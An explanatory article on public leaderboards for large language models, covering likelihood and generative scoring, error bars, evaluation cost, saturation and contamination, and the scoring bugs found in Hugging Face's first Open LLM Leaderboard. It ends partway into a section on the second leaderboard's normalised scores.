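# Public leaderboards for large language models: what they report, what they cost to run, and how far testing can be cut

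## What a leaderboard measures and how a score is computed

A large language model is a program that continues a text, and services such as ChatGPT run on one. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks such models by score. Many leaderboards score models on one or more benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some others, known as arenas, use votes from people who compare two models' answers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and many leaderboards, says in its *Leaderboards documentation* that people mostly use leaderboards to find the best model for a particular job.

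*OpenCompass* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical table of the second kind, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It ranks models by their plain average across six benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview comes first at 81.32, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Kimi-K2.5, tie for fourth at 78.22. Each average combines the marks for a great many individual answers. These marks come from a harness, the software that sends benchmark questions to a model, reads the answers and computes the score.

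### One question, from prompt to mark

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct answer is A, transporter proteins called GLUT4. The other options are insulin (B), hexokinase (C) and a different family of transporters (D).

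The harness first builds a prompt from the question and the four lettered options, ending with the word "Answer:". It usually puts solved examples in front, typically five for MMLU, which makes this a few-shot prompt. The examples show that a letter should come next. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next.

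Likelihood scoring uses those probabilities directly, without having the model write an answer. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.22, C 0.08 and D 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.35 over other tokens. The harness compares the four letters, finds that A has the highest probability, and gives one mark.

A harness can also compare the full texts of the options. It then adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities in each option, log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens), and picks the option with the highest sum. This rule favors short options, because every extra token lowers the sum. An option of two tokens at probability 0.5 each gets −1.39 and beats one of six tokens at 0.7 each, which gets −2.14. If the harness divides each sum by the option's number of tokens, the longer option wins, at −0.36 against −0.69. *Lessons from the Trenches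 on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes several such corrections, and the choice of correction can change the mark.

Likelihood scoring always returns an answer, even when the model was about to write something else. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked them to choose one of five numbers as a forecast of how many readers would get it right. On one item, the small open model Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on the letter A, because it had begun to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together received about five parts in a trillion. The scoring rule still rescaled these tiny probabilities into a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted the readers' success no better than chance.

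In generative scoring, the model writes out its answer. The harness picks a next token, adds it to the prompt, and repeats until a stop condition or length limit ends the text. For example, the model might write that muscle cells take up glucose through GLUT4, "so the correct answer is A". The harness searches the text for a pattern such as "the correct answer is", extracts the letter and compares it with the reference. If the length limit cuts the text off after "GLUT4", or the model ends with "the first option", the search may find nothing. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts such cases as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. After its team improved the extraction rules, failures on its Korean questions fell below 15% for every model. That limit still allows failure rates much larger than the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, which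 can be a point or less.

The comparison with the reference can also fail. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, ran the official solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, through the widely used LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI. The solutions scored about 70% instead of 100%. The developers have since fixed the bug, but the harness's scores on this task from before 23 August 2025 may be too low.

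The wording of the prompt affects a model's score about as much as anything else does. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the EleutherAI harness, tested five open models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two common prompt styles. In one, the model saw only the question, and the harness compared the likelihoods of the answer texts. In the other, the model also saw lettered options, and the harness compared the likelihoods of the letters. Switching to lettered options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%, close to guessing, so neither style was fair to both models.

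The model and the task can limit which scoring method evaluators use. Cao and colleagues write that evaluators usually use likelihood scoring for base models, which have only learned to continue text, and generative scoring for chat models. Many companies also hide their models' token probabilities, so outsiders cannot score those models by likelihood. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore scores open models by likelihood and closed ones by their written answers, so a gap between an open and a closed model in its results reflects both ability and scoring method. For essays and other open-ended tasks without a short reference answer, many harnesses use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers.

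### From marks to a rank

The marks go into a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per question. Here is an example with three invented models and five questions.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Birch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Cedar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

A model's benchmark score is the average of its row. All three models get Q1 right and none gets Q5 right, so neither question helps rank them, though both cost money to run.

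A score matrix has one column per benchmark and records only each model's average score on that benchmark. If the five questions above were a knowledge test, and the same models also took a mathematics test and a coding test, the score matrix might look like this.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 60 | 62 | 58 | 60 | 1 |
| Ash | 80 | 30 | 55 | 55 | 2 |
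| Cedar | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 3 |

Ash leads by 20 points on the knowledge test but still ranks second. A plain average gives every benchmark the same weight, but a benchmark with widely spread scores affects the ranking more. In the OpenCompass table, scores range from 15 to 96 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 63 to 89 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With a weight of one sixth each, AIME can separate two models' averages by 13 points and MMLU-Pro by only 4. Some leaderboards instead use normalised scores, which put benchmarks on a common scale, or the mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins. The score on a single benchmark can also depend on how it is averaged. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging MMLU by subject instead of by question changes the result by several percentage points.

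### The error in a score, and in a difference

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. The standard error is the typical amount by which a score would vary if they had drawn a different sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for answers that are either right or wrong:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 70% correct on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046, or about 4.6 points. With 10,000 questions it is 0.46 points, because a hundred times as many questions cuts the error to a tenth. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so for the 100-question test it runs from about 61% to 79%.

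The formula assumes that questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The problem seems common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%.

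Part of the error in a score comes from the model, because most models choose their words with some randomness and may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Averaging over repeated runs can remove this part, but not the part that comes from which questions the test happens to contain. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of answers per question can cut it by more than two thirds.

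Readers of a leaderboard mostly want to know whether one model is better than another, and the models' separate error bars are a poor way to judge that. Suppose one model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and another gets 730. If the two results are treated as unrelated, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 2.0 points and could easily be chance. But suppose both models get the same 680 questions right and the same 250 wrong, while only the weaker model gets another 20 right and only the stronger gets another 50. The difference comes entirely from these 70 questions, and its standard error is 0.83 points when the models are compared question by question. The 3-point difference is then 3.6 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance.

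This is a paired comparison, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares to giving two students the same exam. If they took exams from different years, the one with the better grade might just have had easier questions. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test without pairing. Pairing reduces the required difference to 8 points, and also collecting many answers per problem reduces it to 2 to 4 points. Miller estimates that a paired test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five.

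Leaderboards rarely make such comparisons possible. Wang points out that a paired standard error is specific to two models, so a single error bar beside each model's name cannot, in general, express it. Readers can compute it themselves only if the leaderboard publishes its response matrix.

### Comparing two rankings

To check a shortened test or a changed prompt, researchers see whether it ranks the models in the same order as the original. A rank correlation expresses the agreement as a number from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). For example, a full test might rank four models Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm, while a short test ranks them Birch, Ash, Cedar, Elm. Of the six pairs of models, five keep their order and one swaps, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho is calculated from each model's change in rank, d, and the number of models, n: 1 − 6 × Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Two models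 moved one place each, so rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings, a reported correlation is hard to interpret without the name of the measure.

A high Kendall's tau is also easier to reach on a short list with wide gaps between the models. *Whose Gold?* (2026) ranked six models by expert judgements and again by crowd judgements, and found a tau of 1.00 between the two rankings. When its team redrew the questions at random, at least one model changed places in 28% of the draws. Redrawing the questions would disrupt the order more on a longer list with smaller gaps.

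### What a leaderboard costs

The bill for a leaderboard is roughly a product:

cost = models × questions × tokens per answer × repeated runs × price per token

Testing 50 models four times each on 10,000 questions costs $10,000 if each answer is 1,000 tokens long and the price is $5 per million tokens. Prompt tokens add to this cost, and few-shot examples make prompts longer.

Every way to save money reduces one of these factors. To reduce the number of questions, an organiser can use a question subset, a small selection from which the full score is estimated, or skip a benchmark entirely and predict a model's result on it from its results on others. Likelihood scoring reduces the tokens per answer. It takes one pass through the model per option, while generation takes one pass per token written (*From Understanding to Generation*, 2025). An organiser can also admit fewer models, run each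 test once, or look for cheaper computing.

These savings affect the error differently. Cutting a test from 10,000 questions to 100 divides the bill by 100 but multiplies the standard error by ten, unless results from other models can fill in some of the missing information. For the same price, adding new questions reduces the error more than repeating old ones. In Miller's example, running each question four times halves the variance, while asking four times as many questions would cut it to a quarter.

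### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, for example, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, no longer report a score on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with that gap's standard error. The count depends on their debatable choice to use the square root of the number of questions in the formula, which treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. With the true number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, though their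 order from least to most saturated hardly changed.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well from memory. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models on text that included the MATH test up to 3,162 times. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, but fell back to the level of models that had never seen the test when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. These models had at most 344 million parameters, far fewer than the models on a typical leaderboard. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that additional training on questions from six benchmarks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 42.5% to 53.3%.

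### Three senses of "reproducible"

People who call a leaderboard score reproducible may mean that running the same code again gives the same number. Randomness in the model's answers makes this difficult. *evalci* (2026) points out that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Turning the randomness off makes the score repeatable, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour being tested. Scores for closed models are also harder to reproduce because their owners can change the models without notice.

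A stricter requirement is that another team's code for the same benchmark gives the same score. Hugging Face found that it often does not. Three harnesses scored MMLU in three different ways and produced different scores and model rankings.

Someone choosing a model most needs a ranking that survives harmless changes to the test. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) made such changes to MMLU for 11 models, and some models moved by up to eight places. In one test, shuffling the answer options alone changed the rank of five models, though the top two, Yi-34b and Llama2-70b, kept their places. That test used about 300 questions from three subjects, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 points. The second- and eighth-placed models were about 7 points apart before the shuffle, so many of the models between them were already too close to rank reliably.

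## The first Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023-2024

The Open LLM Leaderboard started as an internal tool at Hugging Face, which described its origins in a June 2024 post, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. In 2023 one of the company's research teams wanted to reproduce and compare the scores of several published models, and found this nearly impossible. Developers had announced scores without the code behind them, and most had tuned the prompt or the test settings to show their own model at its best. The team decided to run every model itself, using the same questions, order and software, and to publish the results. By the time of the post, the team had evaluated more than 7,400 models, and over two million people had visited the page in ten months.

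### How it ran

The leaderboard ran models through EleutherAI's harness and added little software of its own. Anyone could submit an open model, meaning one whose files are free to download. Hugging Face ran submissions in order of arrival whenever its own computing cluster had spare capacity. The leaderboard's documentation (mariagrandury, *Fix typos in About and FAQ sections*) includes the exact command for repeating a run, and states that each evaluation used one machine with eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Hugging Face left out closed models because it could not run them on its own machines and their owners could change them at any time.

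To keep scores comparable, Hugging Face froze the harness at one version. Any faults in that version therefore applied both to models tested in the summer of 2023 and to those tested in the spring of 2024.

The original table had four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, the ARC science questions, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible next step in a described activity) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In autumn 2023 Clémentine Fourrier, one of the maintainers, announced three more in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023). In Winogrande, a model fills a blank with one of two words. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and DROP is a reading test that requires counting, sorting or arithmetic. The harness scored the multiple-choice tests by likelihood, but GSM8K and DROP required written answers, and most of the later trouble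 came from those two tests.

### Three ways to score MMLU

The first public dispute was about MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Users noticed that LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, scored much lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face traced the gap to the scoring code. Meta had adapted the original program from the Berkeley researchers who made MMLU, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's. HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, included a third program. All three put five solved examples before each question, and their prompts differed only slightly, but they used different methods to determine the model's answer.

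| Implementation | Prompt | What counts as the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Berkeley) | Topic line, question, lettered options, "Answer:" | The most probable of the four letters |
| HELM | The same, with "Question:" before the question | The text the model writes next |
| EleutherAI harness, January 2023 | No topic line; "Question:" and "Choices:" as labels | The most probable of the four full answers, letter plus text |

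The original program compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so a model whose most likely next word is irrelevant can still get the mark. Under HELM it would get nothing. The January 2023 harness compared the whole text of each answer. For a question about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation, it compared strings such as "A. It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism" and "D. It reduced global use of the US dollar".

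Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. The last column below gives the harness score minus the original score, in percentage points.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 | −3.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 | −9.3 |
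| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 | −0.9 |
| RedPajama-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 | +7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 | +9.6 |

The original program and HELM agree to within 2.4 points on every model, so the examples in the prompt seem to have kept most models from writing irrelevant words. But LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by almost 8 points under the original program and trails it by 4 under the harness. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of one score is about 0.4 points, so the choice of questions cannot explain the reversal. Someone who rebuilt LLaMA-65B perfectly and tested it with the harness would have got 48.8%, compared that with the original program's 63.6%, and probably concluded that the training had failed.

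The harness also squeezed the models together. The best and worst scores lie 38 points apart under the original program and 19 apart under the harness, because weak models gained and most strong ones lost. Hugging Face did not explain why, but the scoring formula suggests a reason. The probability of a full answer splits into two parts:

log P(letter and text) = log P(letter) + log P(text | letter)

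When only the letters count, the three weakest models score within two points of the 25% expected from guessing. They have apparently not learned to connect a letter with the option beside it. Counting the text of the options as well seems to raise their scores by 7 to 10 points, because they can then use what they know about which statements are likely to be true.

A strong model's choice of letter already shows its answer, so scoring the option text as well mostly adds noise from the length and wording of the options. Suppose a model gives the correct letter A a probability of 0.6 and the wrong letter C 0.3. Option A has ten more tokens with a probability of 0.85 each, and option C has three more with 0.95 each. The log-probabilities sum to −2.14 for A and −1.36 for C, so the harness marks the model wrong on a question it would have answered correctly by letter. Summing favours short options,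 a bias that EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* also describes.

This account fits Biderman and colleagues' ARC test, where lettered options helped Mistral-7B and hurt GPT-NeoX-20B. But strength cannot be the whole explanation, because Falcon-40B lost only 3 points while LLaMA-13B, a weaker model, lost 9. Larger models lost more within the LLaMA family, but the pattern fails between Falcon and LLaMA, the comparison that mattered most to readers of the leaderboard. The Falcon models' training may have made them better at the full-text format.

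Hugging Face considered using the original MMLU program because it gave the highest average score, reasoning that it would best bring out the models' abilities. But the program considers only the four answer letters, which may help weak models too much, and it needs probabilities that closed models often do not reveal. Hugging Face decided to keep using software maintained by the community. Volunteers had meanwhile rewritten the harness's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face re-ran the whole leaderboard with the new code.

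Even then, the leaderboard did not show the harness's output directly. In August 2023, ykoreeda reported in *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023) that the documented command produced no overall MMLU score, and that averaging the subject scores gave a different number from the one in Hugging Face's results file. A maintainer replied that Hugging Face processed the harness's output with its own code, and that the displayed score was the plain average over subjects. The discrepancy was still unexplained when the thread closed.

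### The failure of DROP

DROP had been on the leaderboard for about three weeks when Hugging Face looked into its scores. Most models scored below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face had also expected DROP scores to rise with a model's average on the four original benchmarks, but they did so for only a few models. Its post on the investigation, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, traces the problem to two faults that reinforced each other.

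The harness scored DROP by comparing the words in a model's answer with the words in the reference answer. The score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's words that are in the reference and recall is the share of the reference's words that the model produced. Before comparing the two texts, the harness split them into words, removed punctuation, and rewrote every number as a decimal so that 10 and 10.0 would match.

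In one of Hugging Face's examples, the correct answer is 10. The model wrote 10, then two line breaks and the start of a new passage about a census. The program split text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars but not at line breaks, so it treated "10", the line breaks and "Passage" as one word. Because that word was not a number, the program left it unchanged, but it converted the reference answer to 10.0. A later step separated "10" from "Passage", but "10" and "10.0" do not match as words, so the correct answer scored zero. The same happened whenever a line break directly followed a number.

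The other fault was that the harness ended each answer at the first full stop, which let the model start a new passage. A capable model that had seen several solved examples in the prompt would give its answer, skip a line and invent another example in the same format until it reached a full stop. The extra words lowered the score even when the number matched. In the census example, the program ended up with seven distinct words. If one of them was correct, precision would be 1/7 and recall 1, for an F1 of 0.25.

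The full stop also made decimal answers impossible. If a model tried to write 12.25, the harness cut it off at the decimal point, leaving "12". Researchers from Zeno, which makes tools for examining model outputs, checked the answers of five models and found no correct decimal answers. They also found that good models that wrote long answers scored lower than others. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B did worse than expected, while Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B scored in line with their results elsewhere. So for at least some pairs of models, DROP mainly measured whether a model happened to stop in the right way.

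Hugging Face tried a partial repair by cutting each saved answer at the first line break and rescoring it. The new scores correlated closely with scores on the other benchmarks. This could not recover text the harness had stopped the models from writing, so a proper correction meant running models again. In 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the model's answer was correct up to the point where the harness stopped it. Of the remaining answers, 40% ended in a number that the full stop might have interrupted. Together these make up 46% of answers, and Hugging Face estimated that more than half were affected once it included those spoiled by the number bug.

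Hugging Face estimated that the full autumn update had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP. That is about 70,000 hours, or an average of up to 35 hours for each of the 2,000-odd models. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, adding the three benchmarks would have cost $140,000. The announcement by clefourrier gives the total as one year. The two figures would agree if the lower one is for a machine with eight GPUs, though Hugging Face doesn't seem to have said so.

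Rerunning DROP with the existing code would have repeated the fault. EleutherAI had followed the benchmark's official code very closely, so a correct test needed a new scoring program. Hugging Face removed DROP until someone could write one, and the benchmark never returned to the leaderboard. Hugging Face's archived table has six benchmarks and no DROP column.

In a comment on the autumn announcement, a user named binhtang independently pointed out one of the faults, the full stop, and quoted Mistral-7B's answer to the first question in the dataset, a correct 10 that ran on into a passage about a basketball team. The user could find this because Hugging Face published the models' answers as well as their scores. The faulty official code had been public for years, but the failure became hard to miss only when thousands of models were tested with it and their scores could be compared with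 other results.

### A colon in GSM8K

GSM8K had a similar fault, which was never fixed on the leaderboard: the harness stopped an answer at a colon. In *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a user gives the example of a model working out an average typing speed. The full answer reaches the correct result, 52 words per minute, but the leaderboard's version stops after "divide by 3:", just before the calculation, and is marked wrong.

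The effect varied greatly between models. According to ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, removing the colon from the list of stop signs raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score from 85.8% to 90.9% and Smaug-Llama-3-70B's from 67.8% to 88.9%. The fault had widened the gap between them from 2 points to 18. It also affected the overall ranking, which used the average of six benchmarks. Smaug's average fell by 3.5 points and Llama-3's by less than one. These figures come from Abacus AI, which makes the Smaug models and had an interest in a higher score. But Hugging Face later confirmed the fault and found models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, that had scored zero on GSM8K and then did well on a harder mathematics test.

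The maintainers knew about the colon and kept it. They argued that the overall ranking should still be fair because every model went through the same code, which helped it on some tasks and hurt it on others. This is the weakest part of their case for a frozen harness. Identical treatment makes scores repeatable, but it doesn't make a rule fair when that rule lowers one model's score by 5 points and another's by 21, and a model penalised here may not gain as much on other tasks. Their practical argument was better. Correcting one benchmark meant rerunning more than 6,000 models, and Hugging Face did not have the computing power. Applying the correction only to new models would have mixed scores from two different rules in one table, which would have been worse than a consistent flaw.

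EleutherAI had by then removed the colon from its current code. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* also list better methods for finding the final answer in GSM8K and related tests. One contributor reported that such a change raised a score on the English part of MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, from 0 to 50%, presumably because the old code had missed nearly every answer. Earlier versions had also overstated the standard errors for groups of tests such as MMLU, and the same release corrected this. So the faults described here are in old versions of the harness. EleutherAI still maintains it and released version 0.4.12 in May 2026.

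### Batch size

The same frozen program could give a different score on another machine. Evaluators usually send a model several questions at once to save time, and the number sent is called the batch size. In *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user reported a DROP score of 0.206 with a batch size of 2 and 0.146 with a batch size of 8. The user also could not match the leaderboard's GSM8K scores, and on some questions got an empty answer where the leaderboard had text. The maintainers replied that they knew batch size affected tests with written answers. They said they always used a batch size of 1, which the documentation did not yet make clear.

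According to the documentation, padding causes such differences. Questions in a batch have different lengths, so the software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which slightly changes the computed probabilities. In likelihood scoring, this can change which option scores highest only when two options are nearly tied. When the model writes out an answer, it can change one token, which then affects every token after it.

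Still, a fall of 6 points out of 21 is far more than the "slight" variation described in the documentation. A fault in how the old harness handled padding may have caused the fall, and DROP's broken scoring could have amplified it. This is one user's report on one setup, and nobody in the thread found the cause. Hugging Face kept the warning about batch size in the documentation for the second version of the leaderboard.

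### How far the ranking depended on the format

Even with every bug fixed, a ranking could still depend on legitimate choices about the test. Alzahrani and colleagues, at Saudi Arabia's National Center for AI, tested how much it did for models of the kind that filled the leaderboard: Yi-6b and Yi-34b, Mistral-7b and its instruction-tuned version, Microsoft's small phi-2, and six versions of Llama 2 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used EleutherAI's harness and tried more than 22 variations, changing the order of the answer options, the symbols beside them, the scoring method, the instructions and the solved examples.

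The most striking results come from moving the correct answer to the same position in every question. This table shows results for five of the eleven models, tested on the full MMLU without solved examples.

| Model | Ordinary test | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34b | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |
| Yi-6b | 61.1 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.6 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
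| Llama2-7b-chat | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama2-7b | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |

Llama2-7b-chat climbs from tenth place to second when the correct answer is always B, which is the eight-place move in the paper's headline. Llama2-7b moves even further in the paper's figures, from last place to first, when the correct answer is always A. That puts it just ahead of a model five times its size. Llama2-7b tends to answer A whatever the question, so its score rises without any gain in ability.

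Yi-34b came first in every column except "Always A", where it missed first place by 0.2 points. The models in the middle of the table changed places much more. No leaderboard would put every correct answer in the same position, so these changes are better evidence of the models' preferences for certain positions than of flaws in the rankings people used. The leaderboard also gave models five solved examples on MMLU, and the researchers found that examples reduce these preferences without removing them.

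Replacing A, B, C and D with other symbols is closer to a harmless change, but it still altered the models' ranking. Agreement with the ordinary ranking was 0.69 with four common symbols such as $ and &, and 0.73 with rare characters. Yi-6b fell from third place to seventh or eighth in some tests, while Mistral-7b hardly moved. The researchers suspected that training had fitted Yi-6b too closely to the benchmark's style, but they could not check this without its training data. The scale of the agreement figures is uncertain, because the paper defines its measure as (tau + 1)/2, where 0.5 would mean no relation between the rankings, but its values for the answer-position tests match ordinary Kendall's tau when recalculated from the scores.

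Some prompt changes barely affected the ranking. Dropping the subject from the instructions, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", kept agreement above 0.9. Using solved examples from another subject, or trivially easy ones, also left the ranking mostly intact. When all five examples had the same letter as their answer, Mistral-7b's reported accuracy fell from 62% to between 35% and 43%, but most of that fall probably comes from comparing different questions. The 62% appears to be for the whole of MMLU, while the lower figures come from three difficult subjects on which Mistral-7b scored only 39% without any examples.

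Alzahrani and colleagues recommend a hybrid scoring method, which shows the model all the options and then compares the probabilities of the answer texts, adjusted for length. It reduced the models' bias toward particular letters but usually lowered their accuracy somewhat, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not make rankings fully stable. The method closely resembles the January 2023 harness code that Hugging Face had abandoned after the LLaMA dispute, differing mainly in that it scores the answer text without its letter and always corrects for length. Comparing letters gives higher scores and matches the numbers in developers' papers, while the hybrid method is less affected by letter bias. Neither clearly gives the true MMLU score.

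### The case for the leaderboard

Critics said at the time that the leaderboard did harm. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, argued that it had led open-source developers to build models that were "useless for real usage". The firm said that the benchmarks had little to do with how people use language models, and that developers were training on the answers to TruthfulQA and then announcing that they had matched GPT-4.

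Nathan Lambert, who had worked on the leaderboard in its early days, replied in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*. He argued mainly that the leaderboard helped people discover models. Hugging Face hosted a huge number of them, and one from an unknown developer with almost no downloads had little chance of being noticed without the basic test that Hugging Face paid for. Small companies could then pick a few candidates and test them on their own work, which was cheaper than testing everything. Lambert thought these users knew the scores were rough, and he advised comparing them with the votes on the Chatbot Arena. He considered it a misuse of the leaderboard for a company to advertise its model as the best because it had narrowly taken first place.

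Lambert also pointed out that independent testing was a check on developers, who could choose flattering prompts for their own announcements. Hugging Face published the evaluation data, and users checked the results. Some plotted MMLU scores against model size to look for suspicious outliers, and anyone could report a model that seemed to have been trained on the test. Hugging Face marked such models as "flagged" and linked to the public discussion.

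The critics were right about contamination, but the claim that the leaderboard was useless goes too far. Hugging Face acknowledged in June 2024 that some developers had included GSM8K and TruthfulQA in their training data. The documentation also warned that merges, models made by combining the parameters of several others, had inflated test scores that did not always carry over to real use. However, when the autumn update added three new tests, the order of the pretrained models (those without further training for chat or other tasks) hardly changed, even though one of the three was broken. Fine-tuned models with 13 billion parameters or more moved around much more. This supports using the leaderboard to choose a pretrained model to build on, the use that both Lambert and the documentation put first. It gives much less support to using it to pick the best of hundreds of fine-tuned variants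 with similar scores.

Hugging Face replaced all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks in June 2024, because models had come close to human scores on several of them and because it had found contamination and errors. The old files remain public in its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, which holds 7,059 datasets, nearly all of them one model's answers to the test questions. Researchers have used such records to work out how few questions a test needs.

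## The second Open LLM Leaderboard, 2024-2025

Hugging Face opened a second leaderboard under the same name in June 2024 and changed nearly everything else, including the questions, how scores were averaged and the order in which models were evaluated. Several of the old tests were saturated or contaminated, and research groups had found questions in MMLU with no right answer.

Hugging Face wanted replacements with carefully checked questions, reliable marking rules and no sign of contamination so far. It settled on these six.

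| Benchmark | What it tests | How the harness marks it | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, with ten options instead of MMLU's four | Most probable option | 10% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, in questions that experts wrote to defeat laypeople | Most probable option | 25% |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries, object-placement and team-allocation puzzles of about 1,000 words each | Most probable option | 50%, 20% and 33% |
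| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 difficult tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or evaluating a logical expression | Most probable option | 5% to 50%, depending on the task |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | Compares the final written answer with the reference | 0% |
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as using a given keyword or format | A program checks the written text | 0% |

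On the four multiple-choice benchmarks, a model had to pick an option without writing out any reasoning, and it could not decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that these benchmarks generally give no credit for "I don't know" anyway, so a guess on this leaderboard could raise a model's score but never lower it.

Hugging Face also stopped using a frozen version of the harness, because people who ran newer versions kept getting scores that differed from the leaderboard's. Staff from Hugging Face and EleutherAI spent a couple of weeks checking the tasks by hand and fixed faults such as stop sequences that cut answers short. The new harness could also put each question in a chat template, the markers placed around users' messages when a chat model is trained.

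### Who gets tested first

The first leaderboard ran models in the order they were submitted, so when some people submitted many variants at once, everyone behind them had to wait. Hugging Face had also noticed that many of the thousands of models it tested had few users.

On the new leaderboard, anyone with a Hugging Face account could vote for models waiting to be tested, and the models with the most votes ran first. If Hugging Face's computing cluster was full and demand for a model was extremely high, the company would consider running it in place of one of its own jobs. Staff and users also drew up a "maintainer's choice" list, which gave priority to models from large companies, start-ups, volunteer groups and a few individuals with a good record.

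Voting is a sensible way to ration free computing if the aim is to answer the questions people are asking. But a model with few downloads will usually get few votes, so voting works against the unknown developers Lambert had praised the first leaderboard for helping.

### Normalised scores

The first leaderboard averaged raw percentages, which made a score of 50% on a two-option test look like half marks when it is what a coin would get. The second one put each score on a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100:

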